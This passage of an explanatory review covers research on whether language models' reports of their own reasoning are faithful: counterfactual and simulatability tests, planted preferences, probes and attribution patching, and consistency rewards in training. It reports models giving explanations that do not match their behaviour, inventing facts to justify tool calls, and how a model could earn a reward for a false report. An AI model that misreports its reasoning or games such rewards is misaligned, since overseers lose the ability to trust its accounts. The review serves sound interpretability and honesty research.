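Suppose 20 out of 100 changes flip the answer, and the reports mention the changed feature in 15 of those 20 cases and in 5 of the other 80. Then φ = (15 × 75 − 5 × 5) / 1,600, or about 0.69. If the reports mentioned the feature half the time whether or not changing it flipped the answer, φ would be 0. If they always mentioned it, φ would be undefined, because M would never vary.

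Phi-CCT tests whether a report names the right cue, but not whether it describes how the model used the cue. It is hard to apply to a report such as "I added in columns", which doesn't refer to anything a researcher could insert or remove. It also misses changes that make an answer less likely without flipping it. An earlier version by Siegel and colleagues captured these by measuring how much the answer probabilities moved.

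Experiments of this kind often insert a single word into the question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that random insertions are often irrelevant or incoherent, and that changing one thing at a time misses how features combine.

### Predicting the model's answers

A broader test is whether the report helps someone predict what the model will do. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how accurately a reader of the report predicts the model's answers to changed versions of a question. The reader is usually a second model, called a *simulator*. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in a 65-year-old man and cites his age. The simulator predicts that the model would not diagnose it in an otherwise identical man of 40. The prediction counts as correct if the model doesn't make that diagnosis.

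The simulator might have predicted that without the report, however. Researchers therefore have it predict both with and without the report, and calculate the *normalized simulatability gain*:

(accuracy with report − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the reports raise the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the normalized gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, which is the share of the simulator's errors that the reports removed. A rise from 90% to 93% would also score 30%. A negative score means the reports made the predictions worse.

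*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used this measure on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or which pedestrians a car should hit. This was not a test of strategy labels, because the models explained their answers in free text, mostly about which factors mattered. For each of seven datasets, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of similar questions. Outside the moral dilemmas, each pair came from real records that differed in at most two features. Five models acted as simulators, including four of the 18.

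Explanations from all 18 models improved the simulators' predictions on average. With explanations from Qwen 3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, a normalized gain of 35.6%. Normalized gains ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. Longer reasoning made little difference.

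A model that answers the same question differently on different attempts can't be perfectly predictable, however honest its explanations are. The researchers estimated that this inconsistency would limit Qwen 3 32B to a normalized gain of 77.8%. Its actual gain was less than half of that, so most of the shortfall must have another cause, such as poor explanations or poor simulators.

The averages include some bad results. The normalized gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. Depending on the model, roughly 6% to 15% of explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, explaining that it followed a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

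Without an explanation, the simulators too often predicted that a changed question would get a different answer. gpt-oss-20b made this mistake in 35.4% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 18.2%. The two strongest simulators gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making weak simulators less likely to predict a change, which an explanation could do just by making the original answer sound well founded.

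### Explanations from another model

An explanation might help a simulator without containing any information available only to the model that wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. In all five families, the models' own explanations were more useful. The GPT-5 family had the largest advantage, with a normalized gain of 35.9% from its own explanations and 31.7% from the substitutes. Gemma 3 had the smallest, at 1.7 points.

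The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The Gemma 3 models had an advantage even though they don't reason before answering, whereas models that do might simply have consulted their reasoning.

The advantage was small, however, since explanations by outsiders provided between 88% and 95% of the normalized gain. Most of what helped the simulators was therefore available to any capable model that agreed with the answer. The rest could arise without access to the computation behind that answer. A model that gives great weight to chest pain will tend to cite it in explanations and rely on it for the next patient too. Its explanations would then predict its behaviour better than an outsider's, even if it made up each one afterwards from its general views about medicine.

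### Human readers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that how much an explanation helps depends heavily on who reads it and how the question changes. They used yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Language models wrote some of the changed questions, and the researchers based others on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation. For example, they replaced a word with a related one, turned "all" into "some", added background facts or reversed an assumption.

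Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker simulator by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. Chains of thought and explanations written after the answer worked about equally well. These gains may be partly an artefact, because the simulators could abstain and explanations may have made them abstain less often.

The researchers also asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail in the explanation. The study was small, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain, but the explanations seem to have increased confidence much more than accuracy.

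The simulator agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, so a report that helps a simulator may not help a person.

### How a false report can predict well

Hong and Roth warn that an explanation can improve predictions of a model's decisions without describing how the model reached them. Suppose a model rejects loan applicants because they are American but reports that it rejects those whose expenses exceed their income. If most Americans in the dataset spend more than they earn and most Canadians don't, a simulator that believes the report will usually predict correctly, because changed applications drawn from real records tend to differ from the originals in nationality and finances together.

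If the two reasons lead to the same answer on 90 of 100 changed applications, the simulator gets 90% right. If it would get 70% right without the report, the normalized gain is 67%, well above the highest average in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model trained to maximise this measure could therefore earn a large reward for a false report. To detect the false report, the checker needs cases where the two reasons lead to different answers, such as a Canadian with a deficit.

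In arithmetic, a true report cannot improve the simulator's accuracy on easy sums such as 36 + 59, because the simulator will predict the right answer without it. The checker needs harder sums, such as 147 + 255. A true report can also score badly because it is hard to use. For example, "I combined dozens of small rules about digits" may be close to the truth for some models, but it doesn't help a simulator predict the next answer.

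Sometimes changing the question cannot show which of two strategies the model used. For example, rounding and compensating always gives the same product as long multiplication if the model makes no mistakes, so the checker would need evidence from inside the model.

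## Checking a report against planted strategies and internal computation

Researchers can check a report by reading the model's internal activity or altering parts of it to see what changes. They can also train the model to follow a strategy they chose, called a *planted strategy*, so that they know what a correct report would contain. In the main experiments so far, researchers have planted sets of preferences, which are simpler than a procedure such as column addition.

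### Why the preferences are random

Suppose researchers trained a model to choose large, quiet flats, and it then reported that it preferred them. It could have guessed this, because most people prefer such flats. If the researchers instead draw the preferences at random, the model is as likely to favour cramped flats as spacious ones, so common sense no longer helps it guess. An accurate report then has to draw on what the model learned in training.

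Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted random preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. The models made choices on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of choice. Macbeth always chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. A character's utility for an option x is

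U(x) = Σ pᵢxᵢ,

where pᵢ is the weight of attribute i, and xᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that 0 is the bottom of the range and 1 is the top. The character picks the option with the higher utility.

To take an invented example with only three attributes, let Macbeth's weights be −60 for floor area, 100 for ceiling height and 20 for natural light. Flat A is large and bright but has low ceilings, with rescaled values of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.5. Flat B is small, slightly darker and has higher ceilings, with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. Then

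U(A) = −60 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.5 = −13,

U(B) = −60 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.4 = 46,

and Macbeth picks the small flat.

The training examples contain only the choices, not the weights. To find out which weights the model learned, the researchers give it new choices and use logistic regression to find the weights that best predict what it picks. They then compare the weights the model reports with these learned weights rather than the intended ones, because a model that was meant to learn −60 but learned −30 should report −30.

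### What GPT-4o could report

Plunkett and colleagues trained each model on 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in all. The weights the models learned correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models to consider a choice and report how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without saying which option they would pick, so the models could not infer the weights from their own choices. The researchers averaged ten replies per character. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models, without the planted preferences, answered the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so guessing explains very little of the result. Still, at a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation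 in the weights, so a developer could not rely on what such a model said about any single attribute.

The researchers next fine-tuned the models on correct reports of the weights for 50 characters, tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For comparison, the highest figure that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. The training was supervised and did not use a consistency reward. It was possible only because the researchers had planted the weights and so knew the correct reports.

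Developers mostly want reports about strategies that nobody planted. The last experiment therefore used 100 new characters making new kinds of choices, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. Nobody had planted preferences for these characters, so the models' choices relied on existing assumptions about what each character would like. Training on reports about planted preferences raised the correlation for these native preferences from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

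This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the results for planted preferences. Native preferences probably follow common sense, so another model might guess them about as well. The question may also have been unclear before training, because the model had to rate how heavily it had weighted each attribute from −100 to 100 without being told what a negative number meant. A model that disliked noise might have answered 80, meaning that noise mattered a lot, when the regression would give −80. Examples of correct reports would show the model how to use the sign, so some of the improvement in both experiments may come from learning that convention. Training a different model on the same examples and asking it to guess GPT-4o's weights would help to test both explanations.

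Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose by certain weights may also have trained it to state those weights when asked, without any introspection. Its reports would then describe how it generally chooses rather than how it made a particular decision. The experiments also covered only choices between options with numerical attributes, so they don't show whether training on these reports would help a model describe how it adds numbers.

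*Strangers to Themselves* gives some reason to expect narrow transfer. It trained four models on records of their own measured behaviour. Models trained on how often they did something under given conditions got better at reporting those rates, but not at predicting what they would do on particular questions. Training on single prompts helped them predict their answers to single prompts, but not their general tendencies. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), by contrast, trained models to report a much more varied set of planted behaviours and found that the skill extended well beyond the kinds in the training data, though it left open whether the reports drew on privileged access.

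### Learning to choose before learning to report

OpenAI doesn't give outside researchers access to the internals of GPT-4o, so Atkinson and colleagues, including Plunkett, repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models. They left each model's own parameters unchanged and trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the model's computation. They saved copies of the adapter, called checkpoints, during training.

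At checkpoint 1000, the choices of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, already followed the planted weights well, with a correlation of 0.82 between learned and planted weights. Its reports correlated with the learned weights at only 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although the model had never trained on reports. The researchers call the second correlation faithfulness, though by itself it measures only accuracy. Someone who tested the model only at checkpoint 1000 would have concluded that it could follow these preferences but not describe them.

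Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all learned to choose about equally well, but only the largest began to report the planted weights accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers could not explain. The failures that Ryd and colleagues found in two smaller models may therefore not occur in larger ones.

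The delay may be peculiar to Qwen3-32B and to how it gave its reports. When the same checkpoints could reason before answering, their reports were fairly accurate throughout training. This was a single run, but it suggests that the early checkpoints held information they could not use when they had to answer at once. Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, showed no delay either. Across 15 training runs with different settings, accurate reports appeared only in some runs of the 31-billion-parameter version. In the other runs where the model chose well, its reports stayed poor.

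Atkinson and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside Qwen3-32B. This transformer passes each token through 64 layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. The researchers removed the adapter from more and more layers, starting from either end, and measured how the choices and reports changed. In the checkpoint that reported accurately, the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier. The researchers suggest that a model can describe its preferences only if it stores them early enough for the later layers that produce the description to use them.

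They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which had not learned to report when they trained an adapter on all 40 of its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate, and its choices remained good. Training only later layers left the correlation between reports and choices at or below zero, so the improvement did not come just from training fewer parameters. At least for preferences like these, a developer might get better reports by choosing which layers learn a strategy, without rewarding the reports.

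### Attribution patching

A report is grounded if it depends on the strategy it describes, and *attribution patching* can provide evidence of this. It is a faster version of *activation patching*, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* used activation patching to find which parts of a model do arithmetic. The researchers stored one component's output while the model ran on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =", then substituted it for the same component's output on "226 − 68 =". If the swap makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component matters to the calculation.

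Activation patching needs a new run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how much the model's output changes when a component's output changes very slightly. Multiplying each component's contribution by its gradient gives an estimate of its total effect. If a component contributes 3 units, and each unit moves the output by 0.2, the estimated effect is 0.6. The estimate can be poor because the gradient may change over those 3 units.

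Atkinson and colleagues used the method to ask whether a model's choices and reports rely on the same parts:

1. They trained pairs of small adapters, one on top of checkpoint 1000 and one on top of checkpoint 3000. Both adapters in a pair learned the preferences of the same new character from the same data. The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the later checkpoint reported accurately.
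2. They gave each adapter 50 prompts that asked for a choice, and turned it up gradually from off to fully on. At seven points along the way, they multiplied the contribution of each part of the adapter by its gradient. Averaging the results gave every part a score for how much it influenced the choice.
3. They did the same with 50 prompts that asked for a report, measuring the effect on the numbers in the report.
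4. They compared the two sets of scores using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the two sets are unrelated.

Suppose an adapter had only three parts, with scores of 4, 1 and 0 for choosing. If their scores for reporting were 3, 0 and 1, the similarity would be 0.92. If the reporting scores were 0, 1 and 4, the similarity would be 0.06.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the adapters that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate group, the parts that mattered most for both choosing and reporting were in layer 38. In the inaccurate group, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

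Because these scores are estimates, the researchers also tested them by intervention. They ranked the parts of each adapter by importance for one task, switched on only the top-ranked ones, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. Even randomly chosen parts recovered more of the effect in the accurate adapters, which also fits with the two tasks sharing parts.

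The method does not require anyone to understand the report, so it could in principle work on a report that nobody can check. However, it distinguishes the accurate and inaccurate groups much better than it classifies individual adapters. Scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.26 in the accurate group and 0.10 in the inaccurate one. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.2 would reject about 30% of the accurate adapters and accept about 12% of the inaccurate ones.

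The comparison is also confounded, because all the accurate adapters were built on the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier. Longer training might have increased the overlap for reasons unrelated to accurate reporting. Another experiment avoided this problem by comparing the 100 original characters within a single checkpoint, checkpoint 1000, which reported some characters' preferences much more accurately than others'. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.20, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero. The researchers treat this as preliminary evidence rather than a finding.

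Atkinson and colleagues consider high similarity sufficient evidence of a faithful report, but low similarity only weak evidence against one. The first claim seems too strong, because a model could use the same parts for both tasks but reverse the sign of every weight in its report, which would make the report grounded but false. Conversely, a model could report accurately using a separate set of parts that happened to learn the same weights. The researchers call such a model a correct confabulator.

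Shared parts would not be enough for Singh and colleagues either, because they think introspection requires a model to represent its own states as well as use them. They note that a model classifying the sentiment of a text also reads its internal states, yet nobody calls this introspection. A developer who only wants true strategy reports probably doesn't need introspection in this strong sense.

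### When no textbook label is true

Planting works well for preferences because researchers can recover the weights from enough choices. Planting a procedure is much harder. Researchers could train a model on thousands of correct sums, or even on worked examples of column addition, but the model might learn another way of producing the same answers, so they would not know which procedure an accurate report would describe. Preferences pose a lesser version of this problem, because the regression shows that the model chooses *as if* it added up weighted attributes but doesn't show how it arrives at the choice.

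*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* shows how much a model's actual method can differ from any label a developer would think of. The study examined how four open models, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, do short calculations such as 226 − 68. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (the smallest units of a layer) in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total there, were enough to calculate correctly. The researchers could match 91% of these important neurons to a simple pattern. One neuron responded strongly to subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180. Others responded when one of the numbers was even or fell within some range. Together, their small effects made 158 the most likely answer.

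To test this account, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on calculations that matched the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it fell on calculations that did not match. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because each calculation draws on several patterns. Switching off the neurons for several of the patterns a calculation matched reduced accuracy much further.

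If a developer gave such a model the labels "column addition", "recall from memory" and "estimate plus last digit", none would be true. The last comes closest, since it describes two of the kinds of rule the model uses, and it fits what Anthropic's researchers found for 36 + 59. A report might be more useful if it named the rules that mattered most, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180", instead of "many small rules". Researchers could check this by switching off the neurons for that rule. Whether a rule counts as part of the model's strategy would then be a matter of degree, so they would need to decide how large an effect makes a rule worth reporting.

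These findings may not hold for every model. The models in the study read and write each number of up to three digits as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. The researchers note that models with a separate token for each digit might use other methods. They also chose which patterns to look for, so they could have missed rules that people don't find natural.

Strategies that a model carries out in writing are easier to check, because the intermediate results appear in a known order. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" along with three worked examples. They trained probes to read the value of each variable from the models' internal activity at every point in the text. The best probe could read A in only about 18% of problems of this type before Qwen2.5-7B began to write its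 reasoning, and in 100% once the model had worked through the steps. Other models gave similar results.

Activation patching then showed that each result depended mainly on the step just before it. When the researchers replaced the model's internal activity at the point where it had written the value of B with activity from another problem, the next result often changed to match that problem. A report that the model had "worked out B, then used it to find A" would have been faithful. The problems were artificial, with single-digit values and a fixed format, and the researchers patched only one model. Others could use the same two tests on any report that names intermediate results, checking when each result appears inside the model and whether changing it changes the answer.

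### Decisions that come before the reasoning

A model may settle on an answer before it writes out its reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They trained probes on the models' internal activity just before the first word of reasoning. Given one case where the model later called a tool and one where it did not, the probes ranked the pair correctly more than 90% of the time for both models on both test sets.

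To test whether this early activity influenced the decision, the researchers calculated the average difference in activity between the two kinds of case, then added it to the model's activity or subtracted it. At the strongest setting, this changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and the direction. A similar adjustment derived from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none.

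In one test, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it could not play songs. When the researchers intervened to push it towards calling a tool, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the tool was for volume, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100. On one test set, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the decisions that this intervention changed. In 53 of them, Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to support the call. A report based on this reasoning would have been false, because the intervention had caused the decision.

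The probe's reading before the reasoning matched its reading at the end a little over 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed the model's early decision in the remaining cases. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests that probes often detect concepts that determine the answer, such as whether an event is impossible, rather than a stored answer. If so, the model already has the information it needs but may not yet have decided.

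How early a model commits to an answer depends on the question. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely each answer was after every step of reasoning. Models often went from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stopped writing, and the remaining steps did not affect the answer. Researchers at Goodfire found that on questions that mainly require recall, probes could identify the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, long before the text revealed it. On harder science questions, the answer became predictable from the probes and the text at about the same rate. So even for the same model, whether the report "I worked it out step by step" is true could depend on the question.

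*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a physics question on which the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 steps of reasoning. Yet the written calculation arrived at 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58, and the model wrote that its result matched none of the options. If it had then chosen the correct option and reported calculating the answer, a checker comparing the report with the text might have noticed the wrong figure, but only the internal evidence would have suggested where the right answer came from.

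### The cost of using these checks in training

Once researchers have planted a strategy, checking a report takes very little compute, because a program only has to compare a few numbers. Planting the strategy and measuring what the model learned takes most of the effort. For the measurement, Atkinson and colleagues used 16 test choices per character, and Plunkett and colleagues used 50. Since training on reports can change the choices, a developer would have to repeat the measurement from time to time. The reward also covers only planted strategies, so its value depends on how well honest reporting transfers to strategies that weren't planted.

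Attribution patching takes far more compute. Scoring one adapter on 50 prompts for each of two tasks, with gradients at seven points, takes 700 passes through the model. A developer could do this for an occasional audit. But the score applies to the adapter rather than to a particular report, so true and false reports from the same adapter would earn the same reward.

Activation patching and switching off neurons can test an individual report, and they provide the most direct evidence about causes. But researchers first have to find the relevant parts of the model. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, so testing each one on a single prompt takes 1,024 extra runs. If researchers already know which neurons implement a rule, they can check whether it affected an answer with one extra run. Further training may move the rule elsewhere in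 the model, though, and they would have to search again.

Once trained, probes take almost no extra compute to run, because they use activity that the model already produces. Esakkiraja and colleagues propose penalising a model during reinforcement learning when a probe can confidently predict its decision before it starts to reason. They have not tested this, and it would not directly reward true reports. A model that decided before reasoning and reported this truthfully would still be penalised. A more sensible consistency reward would compare the probe's reading with the report, and would reward "I decided before I started reasoning" when the reading supports it.

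## How the consistency reward is computed and what it changes

A checker's verdict has no effect on a model until the developer turns it into a reward and decides which part of the output the reward should change. Let C be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let A be 1 if the checker finds that the report and the output agree, and 0 if it doesn't. A developer can combine the two in three simple ways:

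- **Gated.** The whole output earns C × A, which is one point if the answer is correct and the checker finds agreement, and otherwise nothing.
- **Additive.** The whole output earns C + A, so it can get a point for either.
- **Separate.** The tokens of the answer earn C, and the tokens of the report earn A.

### Four answers to one sum

A common method of reinforcement learning, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), compares each output with the model's other outputs for the same question. It turns each reward r into an *advantage*:

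advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

The update makes an output's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a bigger change when the advantage is larger in magnitude. Because only reward differences within the group matter, adding a point to every reward changes nothing, and the model learns nothing from a question if all its outputs earn the same reward.

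Suppose a model solves the earlier problem, 147 + 255, by looking only one column ahead and guessing whether a carry arrives from further right. It answers four times, getting 402 twice and 302 twice, and reports its strategy after each answer. For each result, it truthfully reports once that it looked one column ahead and falsely reports once that it added in columns. If the checker catches both false reports, the group contains one output for each combination of C and A.

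The gated rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The first output therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The additive rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.707. With separate rewards, the algorithm calculates one advantage for the answer tokens and another for the report tokens. For each reward, two outputs earn 1 and two earn 0, so every advantage is +1 or −1.

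| Output | C | A | Gated | Additive | Separate: answer | Separate: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 402, true report | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.41 | +1 | +1 |
| 402, false report | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 302, true report | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 302, false report | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.41 | −1 | −1 |

The gated reward penalizes a truthful report of a strategy that led to a wrong answer as much as a false report accompanying a correct answer. This is a serious drawback for a developer who wants to find out why a model fails. The additive reward neither encourages nor discourages either output. Only separate rewards for the report and the answer encourage the truthful report while discouraging the wrong answer.

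Gated rewards are also rare on hard questions. Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time and, independently, reports truthfully 20% of the time. Only 2% of its outputs receive the point, so about 92% of groups of four contain no reward and provide no training signal. With separate rewards, the report tokens would get a useful signal from 59% of groups.

A reward for the whole output can favour a worse strategy if that strategy is easier to report truthfully. Suppose one strategy gives the right answer 90% of the time but the model reports it truthfully only half the time, while another is right 60% of the time and always reported truthfully. The additive reward averages 1.4 for the first strategy and 1.6 for the second. The gated reward averages 0.45 and 0.6, if correct answers and true reports are independent. With separate rewards, the answer tokens receive an average reward of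 0.9 for the first strategy and 0.6 for the second, so training favours the more accurate one.

The consistency reward works only if the report comes after the answer. If the report comes first, a model can write "I will guess the carry", do so, and get the answer wrong. Its report tokens still receive the full reward because the report was truthful, even though the plan it stated caused the wrong answer.

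### Changing the report or changing the behaviour

The model that rejected American loan applicants while citing their finances could earn a consistency reward either by citing nationality or by starting to base its decisions on finances. A bank using the model would probably prefer the change in behaviour. Similarly, a model that reports adding in columns and then learns to do so becomes more reliable on long numbers.

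The same change defeats the purpose of an audit. Suppose a regulator wants to know why the model rejected applicants last year. If the model has since stopped discriminating, it can truthfully report that it decides based on finances, but that doesn't explain last year's decisions. A change in behaviour is also unwelcome if the model has switched to a cruder strategy, or follows the reported strategy only when asked for a report.

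A developer can freeze the model that answers and train a separate copy to describe it, as Li and colleagues did, so that the behaviour cannot change. A developer could instead freeze the reports and train the behaviour to match them. *Self-CTRL* adjusts both the reports and the behaviour.

*Masking*, a weaker control, applies the consistency reward only to the report tokens, so the update does not directly train the answer. But the same parameters produce both, so a change that improves the reports may also alter the answers.

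A *drift penalty* charges the model for moving away from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained and original models give to each output. If the original model answered 402 with probability 0.6 and 302 with probability 0.4, and the trained one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.23.

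The developer multiplies this by a chosen weight and subtracts it from the reward. Penalising only drift in the answers leaves the reports free to change, while penalising only drift in the reports pushes the change into behaviour. But the penalty is computed only from outputs, so a model that switched from a lookup to column addition and still answered 95 to 36 + 59 would not be penalised, even though a report of the old strategy would now be false.

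To find out whether agreement rose because the reports changed or because the behaviour did, a developer can save a copy of the original model and compare the new reports with the behaviour of both versions. Suppose agreement was 50% before training. If the new reports agree with the new behaviour 80% of the time but with the old behaviour only 55% of the time, most of the improvement came from changed behaviour.

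### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

The simplest working consistency rewards treat the chain of thought as the report and check whether it leads to the final answer, without using a strategy label.

In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on multiple-choice questions from a Chinese judicial exam using ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers and the right format. The model's accuracy rose, but the share of its responses with logical fallacies also rose, from 7% to 31%. Typically the reasoning contradicted the answer. Some responses, for example, ruled out every option and then chose one of them.

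To prevent this, they had a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read the question and the reasoning and list the options judged correct in the reasoning. If the list differed from the final answer, or the reasoning had no clear conclusion, the response lost a point. A fully correct answer gained a point. Apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward was therefore C + A − 1, which produces the same advantages as C + A.

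Training had two stages. In the first, on 500 questions, the model earned rewards for discussing the options one at a time, so that the checker could find a verdict on each. The second stage dropped this requirement and added rewards for correctness and consistency. Partway through the second stage, the researchers also began breaking up the easier questions and recombining their options into new questions.

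They trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way on law questions and US medical licensing exam questions. Averaged over the two subjects, its reasoning matched its answer 91.8% of the time, compared with 75.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The model had been consistent 90.5% of the time before either kind of training, so most of this difference came from preventing a decline.

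The paper also reports that accuracy rose 7.5 points, from 51.4% to 58.9%, but this counts only answers that were both correct and consistent. The abstract of the conference version, *CLARity* (2026), misleadingly calls it "final accuracy". Ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 61.1% to 61.3%. Without the recombined questions, the two-stage training achieved nearly the same consistency but reduced ordinary accuracy to 59.3%. The consistency reward therefore doesn't seem to have made the model better at answering law and medical questions.

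A third model, DeepSeek-V3, measured consistency in these tests. Its judgments correlated at only 0.61 with those of a graduate who checked a sample, so the exact figures are uncertain. One expert in each field also rated 50 responses on a five-point scale. Average scores for correctness and professionalism both rose from 3.3 to 3.5, and the average for readability rose from 3.1 to 3.2.

### Keeping agreement from crowding out accuracy

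Models that answer questions about images have the same problem. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen vision-language models with ordinary reinforcement learning and used GPT-5 to compare the reasoning with the answer in about 719,000 responses from different stages of training. Contradictions persisted throughout training and often became more common. When the two disagreed, the answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning.

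Running a large judge on every training response requires a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter checker increased training time from about 8 hours to at least a day. Cao and colleagues instead used GPT-5's labels to train a small classifier that estimates the probability that a response is consistent. The classifier agreed with GPT-5 on 97% of responses to visual puzzles but only 81% of responses to maths questions, where it missed about a quarter of the inconsistent ones.

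The researchers worried that the consistency reward would outweigh the reward for correct answers. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, which can turn small differences in reward into large advantages. Suppose all four answers to a question are correct, and the classifier gives the responses probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Adding 1 for each correct answer gives rewards of 1.9, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.8, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A difference of 0.1 in the classifier's probability then has as much influence as the difference between right and wrong answers in a group where half are right.

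CORA therefore calculates two advantages, one for the task reward (correctness and format) and one for consistency, and adds them with different weights:

advantage = α × task advantage + β × consistency advantage.

The researchers used α = 1 and β = 0.05 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on spatial questions, which would shrink the advantages in this example to ±0.05. They set β to 0.5 for maths and puzzles. The combined advantage applies to every token of the response, unlike fully separate rewards, so consistency still affects the answer as well as the reasoning.

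On five benchmarks, CORA reduced the inconsistency of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and slightly improved its accuracy compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. On PuzzleVQA, a set of visual puzzles, inconsistency fell from 16.3% to 3.4% while accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.6%. Summing the rewards produced more agreement than CORA on three benchmarks but lower accuracy on all five. The researchers attribute this difference to CORA calculating the two advantages separately, but the summed version also removed the weight β. In a group where every answer is correct, separating the advantages makes no difference unless β is below 1.

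Results were more mixed for smaller models. On PuzzleVQA, the reasoning of Qwen2-VL-2B failed to support its answer in 100% of responses after ordinary training and 99.9% with CORA. Accuracy still rose from 51.1% to 63.4% with CORA, so more consistent reasoning cannot explain that improvement.

Both papers sort responses by correctness and agreement. The table below gives rounded percentages for the larger models, on law questions with CLARITY and on PuzzleVQA with CORA.

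| Response | Law: ordinary training | Law: CLARITY | Puzzles: ordinary training | Puzzles: CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
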